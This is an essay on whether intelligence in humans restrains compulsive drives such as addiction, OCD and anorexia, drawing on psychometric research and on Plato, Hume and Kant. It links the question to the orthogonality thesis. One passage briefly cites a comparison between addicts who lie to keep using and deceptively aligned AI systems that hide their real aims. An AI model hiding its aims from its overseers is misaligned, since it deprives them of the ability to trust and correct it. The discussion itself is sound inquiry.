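# Does higher intelligence in humans reduce narrow compulsive goal pursuit?

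## The question and the terms it uses

Compulsive pursuit means repeatedly pursuing one thing, such as a drug, a ritual or weight loss, despite serious harm to one's other aims. Psychologists and psychiatrists have not settled how it relates to intelligence, and the question also interests people who study artificial intelligence. A more intelligent person might see the harm sooner and stop, but might also be better at keeping the habit going and hiding it. The lives of two doctors illustrate these possibilities, though imperfectly.

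Oliver Sacks, the neurologist who wrote *Awakenings*, took enormous doses of amphetamine at weekends in the 1960s. In Web of Stories' *'The longest running psychoanalysis on record'*, an interview recorded in 2011, he described looking in the mirror on New Year's Eve 1965, after losing 60 or 70 pounds in three months, and telling himself that he would not see another New Year's Day without help. He began seeing a psychoanalyst that January. Sacks said in Time's *Q&A* (2010) that he read a Victorian book on migraine while on amphetamine, decided that he was the person to write its modern successor, and never took the drug again. In Web of Stories' *The story of Migraine and amphetamines*, he attributed his drug use partly to a feeling that his creative life had ceased. Recognizing the danger led him to seek help, but his strong desire to write a book seems to have had a good deal to do with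 his stopping. He still wanted the drug, and more than forty years later he would not dare keep it in the house.

William Halsted, the first professor of surgery at Johns Hopkins, became addicted to cocaine in the 1880s while testing it on himself as a local anaesthetic, and then to morphine. Most of his colleagues believed he had recovered. Wright and Schachar (2020), in *More Relevant Facts and Analyses on Halsted's Addiction and Its Consequences*, quote a private history by his colleague William Osler, who wrote that Halsted never got below three grains of morphine a day (a little under 200 milligrams) and worked comfortably on it. They argue that Halsted built his celebrated training programme for surgeons partly to hide the addiction. Layers of junior surgeons did much of the operating and teaching, so the service ran well in his absence and few people saw him closely. Wright and Schachar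 infer this motive from how the programme worked, but Halsted also had a model for the programme in the German hospitals where he had studied. Osler also described Halsted's struggle with the drug as a "daily battle".

Stories like these cannot show how often either happens, because biographers write about people who achieved a great deal, and a clever addict whose career collapsed at thirty leaves little record. But the stories do raise two questions. Do more intelligent people fall into compulsive pursuit less often? When they do fall into it, does their intelligence help them restrain the drive or help them act on it?

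### Intelligence and what it is not

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. General intelligence is the ability that all the tests measure in common. According to *Genetics and intelligence differences*, it accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores when a broad sample of people takes a varied set of tests, and on one view its core is the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly. Two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, although nobody knows why the tests correlate. An IQ score is an estimate of general intelligence. Testers scale it to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2 per cent score above 130.

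Self-control, unlike intelligence, is the ability to keep to a plan when a more tempting option is available. A person can understand the harm of smoking and still smoke. Education correlates with intelligence but also depends on persistence, health and family money. Capusan, Davis and colleagues (2025) therefore analyse schooling separately in *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder*, which followed 573,855 Swedish men tested at about age 18. They also split the genetic influences on schooling into a cognitive part and a remainder.

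Wisdom is good judgement about which aims are worth having. If intelligence means skill at finding means to an end, nothing guarantees that wisdom comes with it, although *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) observes that we like to think it does. IQ tests come fairly close to measuring this skill, since they contain no questions about which ends to choose. They are an imperfect measure because they take an hour or two in a quiet room, while Halsted had to use this skill for decades to hide his drug addiction.

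### Compulsion and what it is not

Psychiatrists have no agreed definition of compulsion. In *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019) found 28 papers on the general subject, but only 15 defined it, and they did so in nine different ways. They propose that compulsive behaviour consists of repetitive acts that a person feels he or she "has to" perform while knowing that the acts do not fit the person's overall goal. By this standard, someone who flicks a light switch for two hours a day, enjoys it and feels free to stop is not acting compulsively. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* adopts the same definition and adds that bad consequences are not part of it, since many people with tics, hair-pulling or obsessive-compulsive disorder can hold back for a while when acting would harm them.

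Compulsive pursuit, as defined at the start, is a wider term. It covers pursuit that harms a person's other aims, whether or not the person feels any inner conflict. A definition that required conflict could exclude people with anorexia, whatever their intelligence, because they may feel little conflict about losing weight. However, the wider term also covers some conduct that Luigjes and colleagues would class as a bad choice freely made.

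Impulsiveness is acting before weighing the consequences. Luigjes and colleagues give the example of someone who buys a sports car they cannot afford, wholly wanting it at the time and regretting it later. A compulsive drinker, by contrast, may know while pouring the drink that it is a mistake. *Overlapping Spectrum of Impulsivity and Compulsivity Across Psychiatric Disorders* distinguishes the two by motive, so that gambling for excitement is impulsive and gambling to escape a bad mood is compulsive. In practice the two overlap. Addiction often starts with pleasure and grows more compulsive in its later stages. According to *Reclaiming obsessionality*, clinicians still disagree about whether impulsiveness and compulsion are opposite ends of one scale or separate traits that a patient can have at the same time.

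Strong commitment can look like compulsion. A cellist who practises six hours a day gives up evenings with her friends, but the music matters more to her, and she would practise less if her wrist began to fail. A compulsive pursuit continues even when it damages other things the person cares about deeply. Commitment and compulsion are hard to tell apart when someone has come to value one thing above everything else, as some people with anorexia appear to.

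A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. A compulsion need not involve a final goal. A man who washes his hands twenty times in a row may want only to relieve his dread, and would skip the washing if the dread would lift without it. Most final goals, such as the happiness of one's children, involve no compulsion.

### Four places to look

Addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder, anorexia nervosa and absorbing interests could all count as compulsive pursuit, because in each a narrow drive (a strong motive aimed at one kind of object or act) can crowd out the rest of a person's life. They differ in whether the person wants the drive. Clinicians call a drive ego-dystonic (unwanted) if the person wishes to be rid of it and ego-syntonic (endorsed) if the person approves of it.

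In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), people repeat acts such as washing or checking, often in response to intrusive thoughts. Patients often regard their rituals as senseless, so the drive is usually unwanted. Luigjes and colleagues note that patients with addictions can often say why they started, for pleasure or relief from stress, but that many later struggle to understand why they go on. People with anorexia nervosa restrict food to the point of dangerous weight loss. The loss feels like an accomplishment at first, and many patients defend the aim even when the illness threatens their lives. People normally endorse an absorbing interest, such as a single subject that fills most of their waking hours, and it counts as compulsive pursuit only if it seriously damages other things they care about. Absorbing interests are useful for comparison because neither a drug nor starvation is acting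 on the brain.

The question also requires distinguishing use from disorder for alcohol, drugs and gambling. Use means taking the substance or gambling at all, while disorder means meeting the diagnostic criteria for addiction. For alcohol, the American psychiatric manual (DSM-5) requires at least two of eleven signs within a year, such as craving or failed attempts to cut down. Solly, Albertella and colleagues (2025), in *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions*, describe a similar range in gambling, from recreational through hazardous to disordered, and note that people can stay at the hazardous level or improve without ever reaching a diagnosis. Confusing use with disorder can lead to the wrong answer about intelligence. Several studies cited in *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences* found that more intelligent people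 drink more, but some of the studies with contrary results had arguably measured harm from drinking instead of drinking itself.

### How researchers test for a link

Researchers use medical records and data on families and genes to study whether IQ affects addiction, because they cannot assign IQ at random. Four measures come up repeatedly in this research.

A **hazard ratio** compares the rates of new diagnoses in two groups over the follow-up period. Suppose that each year doctors diagnose alcohol use disorder in 6 of every 1,000 low-scoring men and 4 of every 1,000 average-scoring men. The hazard ratio is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. The low scorers' absolute risk is still small in this example, since 994 of every 1,000 go the year without a diagnosis.

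Such a ratio is hard to interpret because low scorers differ from other people in many ways. In the Swedish data, they had more often grown up in crowded homes and had parents with alcohol or drug problems. A **sibling comparison** removes much of this difference by comparing brothers or sisters with different scores. For example, if 60 of the lower-scoring brothers and 50 of the higher-scoring ones in 1,000 pairs receive a diagnosis during their lives, the ratio is 1.2. If the ratio was 1.5 among unrelated men, family background probably explained part of the original gap. The method is limited because brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, one brother may have had an illness or injury that the other escaped, and there are far fewer useful pairs than people in the full sample.

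**Mendelian randomisation** uses gene variants linked to a trait to test whether the trait affects an outcome. People inherit the variants more or less at random at conception, so later behaviour such as drinking cannot have altered them. Suppose people with a certain set of variants score 3 IQ points higher on average and have a 6 per cent lower rate of alcohol use disorder. If the variants affect the disorder only through intelligence, each point lowers the rate by about 2 per cent.

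That "only" is a strong assumption, since many variants influence several traits at once. Capusan and colleagues found signs of this in their data and relied mainly on a version of the method that corrects for outlying variants. *Educational attainment impacts drinking behaviors and risk for alcohol dependence* (Rosoff, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) applies the same approach to schooling, using 53 variants. Researchers can also use it to test whether alcohol affects cognition. In *Alcohol consumption and cognitive performance*, a study of more than 34,000 European adults, drinkers did better than abstainers on word recall, by the equivalent of 2 or 3 IQ points. But people with a variant that makes drinking less likely scored the same as everyone else, which suggests that alcohol did not cause the drinkers' advantage. The margin of error, which is often wide when a variant shifts behaviour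 only slightly, did not rule out considerable harm from drinking.

A **genetic correlation** is the degree to which the same genetic variants influence two traits, on a scale from -1 to 1. If ten variants each raise IQ by the same amount, and seven of them also raise the risk of some disorder while three lower it, all by equal amounts, the correlation is (7 - 3) / 10, or 0.4. Real estimates use very large numbers of variants with unequal effects. A genetic correlation does not show whether either trait affects the other, or in which direction.

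These comparisons depend on when people took the intelligence test. *Intelligence Test Scores Before and After Alcohol-Related Disorders* (Grønkjær, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 2,499 Danish men at the military draft, at about age 20, with their scores on the same test at about 62. Men who later received an alcohol-related hospital diagnosis averaged 95.0 at the draft, against 100.5 for the others. By the second test the averages were 86.4 and 95.7, so the later scores alone would put the gap at about 9 points, when it was 5.5 before the diagnoses. Only 13 per cent of the men invited took part, and they were healthier and better educated than those who did not, so the exact figures may not hold for Danish men in general. Starvation can also impair thinking in people with anorexia, which makes hospital patients' scores a poor guide to their intelligence before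 the illness. Childhood scores are safer than draft scores, because heavy drinking may have begun before the draft. To allow for this, Capusan and colleagues repeated their analysis without the first five years after conscription.

### The orthogonality thesis and three views of the human cases

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis in a discussion of artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. It is a claim about which minds are possible, not how common they are.

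People use human examples here because humans are the most intelligent agents whose whole lives anyone has been able to observe. If intelligence reliably gave people sensible aims, that might be some reason to expect the same of machines. A brilliant surgeon who protects a morphine habit for decades seems to be a reason not to expect it. *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, compares people with addictions to AI systems that hide their real aims. People with addictions often lie to those close to them to keep using. They also pursue some of the intermediate goals that Bostrom expects of almost any capable agent, though they do not try to become more intelligent.

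Three views of the human cases compete. On the restraint view, intelligence tends to restrain narrow drives. On the service view, people use their intelligence to satisfy their strongest drive, not to judge it. On the competing-aims view, intelligence restrains a drive only when the person has other aims that conflict with it.

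## The case that intelligence restrains narrow drives

According to the restraint view, more intelligent people foresee the consequences of their acts better and keep more of their aims in mind when they choose. They will therefore judge a drive that damages most of those aims as not worth following, and will tend to resist it. So compulsive pursuit should become rarer as intelligence rises.

Higher intelligence could help a lawyer who has begun to drink at lunchtime. She might work out in March that the drinking will keep her from making partner in the autumn, and stop while stopping is still fairly easy. She might also think of her daughter, her liver and her afternoon clients as she reaches for the bottle, and then she would drink only if she wanted the wine more than all of them together. Her goals need not change, because she already wants to be a partner and a good mother and only has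 to see that the drinking gets in the way. The doubtful part of this argument is that recognizing the conflict will lead her to stop.

### Reason and appetite in Plato

In book IV of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates asks how a man can be thirsty and yet refuse to drink. He argues that the same part of a thing cannot pull in opposite directions at once, so the man's soul must have at least two parts. Appetite draws him to the drink and reason forbids it. He says thirst is a desire for drink only, not for good drink, which makes it a narrow drive. Reason should rule because it "is wise, and has the care of the whole soul" (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Internet Classics Archive). This is close to the modern claim that an intelligent person weighs a drive against everything else he or she cares about.

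Plato thought that reason sometimes loses to desire. Socrates tells of Leontius, who passed some corpses and wanted to look at them, though the idea disgusted him. He covered his eyes at first, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and cursed his own eyes. Socrates concludes that the soul has a third part besides reason and desire, called spirit, which includes anger. Spirit normally sides with reason, but a bad education can corrupt it. So in Plato's account, people need a well-trained spirit as well as reason to resist their desires. His "reason" also includes wisdom, which an IQ test does not measure.

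### Balancing goals as part of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker considers balancing goals part of intelligence itself. "Intelligence consists of satisfying multiple goals, not just one at all costs," he said in a 2023 Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*. He was discussing imagined AI systems that wipe out humanity to eliminate cancer, which he called "artificially stupid". He had also argued in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an add-on to it. If Pinker is right, a man who gives up his job, marriage and health for a drug is doing badly at what intelligence is for.

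However, Pinker also writes in the Popular Science essay that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence", and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The two claims are compatible if intelligence helps a person balance the goals they already have but doesn't add new ones. But then it could not restrain someone who had only one goal left, or who cared about one goal far more than all the others.

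Pinker's sense of "intelligence" also differs from what an IQ test measures. A typical test puzzle has one right answer and involves no conflict between goals. People who are good at such puzzles may also be good at balancing their aims, but that claim needs evidence beyond a definition.

### Staying healthy as a reasoning task

Some of the evidence comes from health research. In *Intelligence Predicts Health and Longevity, but Why?*, Gottfredson and Deary (2004) describe looking after one's health as a job, and point out that IQ predicts job performance better than any other single measure. The job is to notice hazards, deal with them in time and change habits so that the hazards do not return. Many people find this hard. In one study the paper cites, 26 per cent of outpatients at two city hospitals could not tell from an appointment slip when their next appointment was, and 42 per cent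 did not understand directions for taking medicine on an empty stomach.

Intelligence also seems to matter a good deal for survival. In 1932, Scotland gave an intelligence test to nearly every 11-year-old. Researchers later traced the children from Aberdeen and found that a child who scored 15 points lower than another was 79 per cent as likely to live to 76.

Smoking is the closest thing to a narrow drive in these data. Among Scots who had taken the 1932 test, those who had ever smoked and those who had not did not differ significantly in childhood IQ. Most of the smokers had started in the 1930s, when the public did not know the risks. By the 1970s the risks were becoming clear, and the rate of quitting was 33 per cent higher for each extra 15 points of childhood IQ (25 per cent after adjustment for social class). This pattern fits the restraint view, because intelligence made little difference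 until there was a known harm to weigh against the pleasure.

The rest of the health research supports the view less than it seems to. Gottfredson and Deary report that many patients fail to follow treatment because they cannot understand it, not because they are unwilling, whereas someone addicted to heroin for ten years usually understands the harm quite well. The hospital studies therefore support the claim that intelligent people foresee harm better, but they provide little evidence about whether foresight overcomes a strong desire. Intelligent people may also live longer for other reasons, such as safer jobs or healthier bodies from birth. Among the Scottish men, those with higher IQs were more likely to die on active service in the Second World War, so intelligence did not protect them from every danger they could foresee.

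### Delay discounting

Most compulsive pursuits offer something now and take something away later. Psychologists study choices of this kind through delay discounting, the rate at which a reward loses value to a person as it moves further into the future. Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, describe three formulas for it. The one that matters most here is the hyperbolic formula:

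V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today. The discount rate, k, differs from person to person, and a higher k means more impatience.

Suppose someone can have £50 today or £100 in 60 days. A person with a discount rate, k, of 0.01 per day values the delayed £100 at 100 / (1 + 0.01 × 60), or £62.50, so she waits. If k is 0.05, the value falls to 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 60), or £25, and the person takes the £50.

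The formula also produces changes of mind. If both payments are delayed by another 60 days, the choice is between £50 in 60 days and £100 in 120 days. The impatient man now values them at £12.50 and about £14.30, so he decides to wait for the larger sum. But once 60 days have passed and the £50 is available immediately, he takes it. A drinker who sincerely resolves on Monday to stay sober on Friday, and then drinks, may be making the same kind of choice. He correctly foresaw the harm when he made the resolution and may still foresee it when he drinks.

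More intelligent people discount delayed rewards less steeply, though the link is modest. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of -0.23, which means that intelligence accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in discounting. Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020), in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, doubted that the result held for people in general. More than half of the studies were of children, and of the three that did not involve special groups such as psychiatric patients, only one had found a significant link.

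Their own study largely removes the doubt. It used data on 1,206 American adults aged 22 to 37, who chose between hypothetical sums such as $100 today and $200 in a month. After each choice, a computer raised or lowered the immediate sum to find the amount the person valued as much as the delayed one. People with higher general intelligence discounted delayed rewards less, with correlations of 0.21 for a $200 reward and 0.25 for $40,000. Keidel and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and also found a consistent link, which was stronger than the link with any personality trait.

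Income and education may explain part of the link. When Yeh and colleagues held both constant, the average correlation between discounting and the relevant mental tests fell from 0.18 to 0.12. That adjustment may overcorrect, since intelligence itself helps people get through school and earn more.

The same data are weak evidence against the claim that intelligent people wait because they can hold more of their aims in mind. If that were the reason, working memory (the ability to keep several things in mind while using them) should matter a lot. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues tested this explanation in *Individual differences in delay discounting*. In the American sample, however, the working-memory test correlated with discounting at only about 0.1, and the link was no longer significant once income and education were held constant. Vocabulary had a stronger correlation, at about 0.26.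 The evidence is weak because a single memory test using pictures of animals and food is a poor measure of whether someone remembers her daughter while pouring a drink. Still, the claim has less direct support than the one about foresight.

People with addictions discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people do. MacKillop and colleagues (2011), in *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior*, combined studies of alcohol, tobacco, other drugs and gambling. The gap was 0.61 standard deviations in clinical samples, which means that the average addicted person was more impatient than roughly 73 per cent of the comparison group. It was 0.45 in non-clinical samples. These comparisons cannot show whether the impatience or the addiction came first, and years of heavy drug use may make a person more impatient.

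Combining the two links gives a rough estimate of how far differences in patience could explain the lower IQ scores of people with addictions. If intelligence affected addiction only by making people more patient, a group that discounts 0.61 standard deviations more steeply should score about 0.61 × 0.23 = 0.14 standard deviations, or 2 points, lower on IQ. The Danish men who later received alcohol-related diagnoses had scored 5.5 points lower at the draft. The 2-point figure is probably an underestimate, because discounting tests are not very reliable, which makes both links look weaker than they are. Even so, patience seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either intelligence also affects addiction in other ways, or family background and similar influences account for much of the difference.

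### Self-control as a separate trait

The main objection to the restraint view is that self-control, not intelligence, holds a drive back. For example, a better understanding of what he was about to do would not have stopped Leontius.

A study in Dunedin, New Zealand, enrolled 1,037 children born in 1972 and 1973, measured their intelligence and self-control in childhood, and has followed them into middle age. *Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort* (Slutske, Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues, 2023) examined which of them had developed a gambling problem by age 45, using a definition broader than the psychiatric diagnosis. Higher childhood intelligence was associated with lower odds of a problem (an odds ratio of 0.81, where 1 would mean no link). Low childhood self-control was associated with higher odds (1.22), as was coming from a poorer family. The two ratios are about equally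 far from 1, so intelligence was not obviously the more important trait. If the brighter children also tended to have more self-control, each trait's link to gambling problems may partly reflect the effect of the other.

Genetic evidence also suggests that impatience matters apart from intelligence. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, studied 134,935 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Steep discounting, a strong preference for sooner rewards over larger later ones, had a genetic correlation of -0.39 with intelligence, 0.38 with tobacco use disorder and 0.25 with cannabis use disorder. Many of the links between discounting and other traits remained after the researchers removed the genetic influences that discounting shares with intelligence, education and executive function (the mental skills people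 use to direct their attention and actions).

Self-control also covers several different traits. In the American sample, people who rated themselves as conscientious were no more patient about money than anyone else. Laboratory tests of control show a different pattern again. In *The relationship between executive functioning and addictive behavior*, Kräplin, Joshanloo and colleagues (2022) gave nine tests of executive function to 338 young adults in Dresden and interviewed them each year for three years. People who did worse on the tests increased their drinking, smoking, gaming or gambling faster, but they did not come to meet more of the criteria for addiction. The Dresden groups hardly differed in IQ, at 103.7 for those with an alcohol or tobacco disorder and 104.8 for those with no addiction. Most cases were mild, and the study excluded people in treatment and users of illegal drugs,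 so it could easily have missed a link with severe addiction.

A defender of the restraint view can accept most of this and still hold that intelligence tends to restrain narrow drives, without claiming that it does so alone. On this weaker version, intelligence helps people see which drives to resist and self-control helps them do it, much as reason needs the help of spirit in Plato's account. But this concedes a good deal, because a very intelligent person with poor self-control might see the damage more clearly and still be no safer than anyone else.

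### What the restraint view predicts

If intelligence restrains narrow drives, more intelligent people should develop addictions less often, and the difference should remain when researchers compare brothers with different intelligence scores. More intelligent people need not avoid alcohol or drugs altogether, since a glass of wine with dinner interferes with few of a person's goals. The difference should therefore be larger for substance use disorders than for substance use, and it should grow when people learn that a substance is harmful, as it did with smoking.

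Unwanted compulsions are a harder test. A woman who checks the stove forty times a night generally already knows that the checking is pointless and is ruining her sleep, so intelligence should do little for her if it restrains drives only by helping people foresee harm. If it also helps people control what they do, more intelligent people should have fewer or milder compulsions. Finding that patients with OCD are about as intelligent as everyone else would count against the idea that intelligence improves control.

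On this view, intelligent people with endorsed drives will notice sooner that the pursuit is wrecking their other aims, and will give it up. A bright student with anorexia should see that starving herself will cost her the degree she wants. This works only if she still wants the degree enough. However, Thorpe and colleagues found that the genetic influences on steep discounting correlate negatively with those on both OCD and anorexia. The ability to put off a reward may protect people from alcohol and drugs, but it can also help someone with anorexia to keep starving herself.

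## The case that intelligence serves whatever drive is strongest

On the service view, intelligence makes people better at getting what they want but does not change what they want. A more intelligent person who wants a drug above everything else would therefore be better at getting it, much as patience helps someone with anorexia keep restricting food.

### Hume's argument

The classic argument for this view comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, written in the 1730s. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacks Plato's idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person. By "passion" he means any desire, aversion or emotion. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and so can never oppose a passion.

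Hume held that reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts. Knowledge of causes also serves a desire that is already there. A woman who dreads toothache and learns that sugar rots teeth may start avoiding sugar, because her dread of the pain has spread to its cause. Her reasoning directed a dread she already had. If she cared about neither sugar nor pain, learning that one leads to the other would not move her to act.

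Hume then argues that only an impulse can hold back another impulse. If reasoning cannot produce an impulse, it cannot stop one either, so he concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume allows that reasoning can change what people do in two ways. It can show that a passion rests on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit and learns that it tastes foul, or that the chosen means will not work. If a passion involves neither mistake, Hume thinks reason can neither justify nor condemn it, even in a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. More relevant to compulsion, he writes in the same passage that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what I myself admit is my lesser good to my greater. On this account, a man who drinks while knowing that he would be happier sober has made no error that better reasoning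 could correct.

Hume can also explain why Plato's thirsty man refuses to drink. Some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. What we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones, and Hume adds that nobody manages this every time.

### How well the premises hold up

Suppose a smoker's doctor tells him there is a shadow on his lung, and he quits that afternoon. Hume would say the news moved him only because he already wanted to live, and that it would not have moved someone who wanted to die. This is plausible, but a follower of Hume can explain any case this way by supposing a desire that nobody had noticed. If someone reads about a famine and starts sending money, the follower can say she had cared about strangers all along. It is hard to think of an observation that would show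 otherwise, so the premise that no fact by itself creates a desire looks more like a way of describing motives than a discovery about them.

The premise that only a desire can oppose a desire seems roughly right, but it gives the service view limited support. A drinker who pours her whisky down the sink on Sunday, because she knows how badly she will want it on Monday, is using her foresight against a drive. Hume can say that she is serving a different desire, to be sober. But on Monday that desire would have been the weaker of the two, and her intelligence helped her act on it. The service view therefore needs a measure of a drive's strength that doesn't depend on whether the person acts on it. Otherwise the view is true of everybody and predicts nothing. The craving people report, or the price they will pay for a dose, would be a better measure.

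Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be false because it does not represent anything. He writes that his anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or his height does. This is hard to believe about anger, since people are angry *about* something, but easier to believe about a craving for nicotine, which is much like thirst. The wish to be thin falls somewhere in between, because it often comes with the belief that thinness is an achievement, and a person can question that belief.

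Hume was wrong to think that a passion yields as soon as we see that it rests on a mistake. People who know that a glass floor will hold them can still be terrified of stepping on it, and Sacks still feared having amphetamine in the house decades after concluding that it was killing him. If drives can outlast the beliefs that once supported them, reasoning has even less power over them than Hume supposed.

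### Capacity and the disposition to use it

Hume was writing about reason in general, not about why some people reason better than others. The psychologist Keith Stanovich's account of these differences would explain how a very intelligent person could leave a drive unexamined. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009), he divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces quick, automatic responses, including well-practised habits. The algorithmic mind is the mental capacity to override those responses and imagine alternatives, and IQ tests measure this capacity. The reflective mind contains the person's goals and beliefs, along with the disposition to question them and to start an override.

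A gambler might have the capacity to work out his expected loss at roulette in seconds, but lack the disposition to do it while he is at the table. Stanovich adds that rational thought also takes learned knowledge, such as the rules of probability, and that IQ tests assess only the capacity. His research group found that intelligence was a "mild predictor at best" of rational thinking. Some useful habits, such as going through all the possible outcomes before choosing, take very little capacity. Stanovich reports that intelligence does not limit this habit much, yet many people fail to do it.

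The mild link between intelligence and questioning one's aims gives only limited support to the view that intelligence serves the strongest drive. If people who question their aims are better at resisting harmful drives, more intelligent people should be slightly better at it too.

In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, Stanovich writes that a narrow theory of rationality takes desires as given, and might count even Hitler as rational if he pursued his aims consistently. Under a broader theory, rationality also depends on whether the desires are good. People can judge their own desires because they have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, many smokers wish they didn't want cigarettes.

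A follower of Hume can accept all this, since a wish to be rid of a craving is itself a desire. A person's second-order desires may also be no better than their other desires. Stanovich compares examining one's own desires to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailor must stand on some planks while replacing others. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV*, he warns that the sailor might be standing on a rotten plank. Some people with anorexia want to be thin and also approve of wanting it. For them, careful reflection could well strengthen the drive.

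### Blind spots and motivated reasoning

Intelligence may not help people notice when their own thinking has gone wrong. Most people believe that they are less prone to common biases than others are, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich found that people who did better on measures of mental ability and reflective thinking had larger blind spots. Their extra confidence was not justified, because the size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased that person was when tested.

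The study by West and his colleagues found only that higher ability does not help people see their own biases. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the magazine for reporting that clever people are more biased, and points out that West and his colleagues say most biases are *less* common in people of higher ability. A clever drinker may be unusually sure that his reasons for drinking are sound, but nobody in the study was asked about anything like this.

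A bolder claim is that intelligent people use their ability to protect what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, because only 75 per cent of users improved, against 84 per cent of the others, but it looks effective because 223 is by far the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. Across all versions, 59 per cent of participants got the answer wrong.

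More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people accepted the quick, wrong reading when they liked it, and did the harder calculation only when they didn't. This is what we would expect if intelligence serves the strongest drive. However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

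Later studies have mostly failed to find that political bias is greater among more numerate people. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) gave the same numbers to a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, using gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control itself, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate and a statistically insignificant 2 points among the more numerate, the reverse of the original finding.

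Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams. One, in Australia, succeeded. Six failed, including Ballarini and Sloman (2017), *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, and three had mixed results, including Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. More recently, Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found no effect when they grouped 1,000 adults by political identity, but found one when they grouped them by prior opinion on gun control. However, their participants got about half the answers right, no better than guessing, and Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for the same link with prior opinion and found none.

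Numerate people are probably no more biased than others, but their ability doesn't seem to reduce their bias. The political gap in the large American sample did not shrink as numeracy rose. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, likewise found among Germans that political bias in judging factual claims was distinct from education and political knowledge. Making the evidence easier to read does seem to help. When Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, added percentages to a similar table, the bias fell substantially.

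It is unclear how far any of this applies to compulsion. Kahan and colleagues explain the bias partly by the fact that an ordinary voter loses nothing by being wrong about gun control, but a heroin user who is wrong about heroin may be seriously harmed. In any case, Hume's argument doesn't depend on self-deception, because a person can see the facts perfectly and still want the drug. If intelligent people did twist the evidence to suit their drives, they would lose the benefit of better information, the one kind of help Hume thought reason could give. The failed replications are some reason to think that intelligent people keep this benefit.

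### Whether reason can choose ends

Immanuel Kant and his followers reject Hume's starting point. They hold that people can use reason to test their aims as well as to find means. They say a person should act only on principles that everyone could follow, and should treat people, including himself, as ends and never merely as means. Kant thought this ruled out drunkenness, since a drunk man gives up his ability to reason. If he was right, reasoning can show that a drive is wrong even when the person wants its object for its own sake and has made no factual mistake.

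A person can condemn a drive without stopping it, though, and Kant accepted that people often know their duty and fail to do it. He also thought that people need no special cleverness to know what duty requires. So even if Kant was right about reason, it would not follow that people with an IQ of 130 have fewer compulsions than people with an IQ of 100.

Moral realists hold that some things really are good or bad, whatever anyone wants, and that people can discover which. Hume argues against deriving morality from reason in Book III of the *Treatise*, but many philosophers think he goes too far. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. The man has his facts straight, yet he seems irrational. A realist can likewise say that a woman who values thinness above her life is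 wrong about what matters. This reply applies to drives that people endorse, which Hume's two kinds of correction can miss. It helps much less with a father who drinks away the rent, because he usually agrees already that he is doing wrong. The reply would also favour intelligent people only if the ability that IQ tests measure helps people discover what is worth wanting, which is far from obvious.

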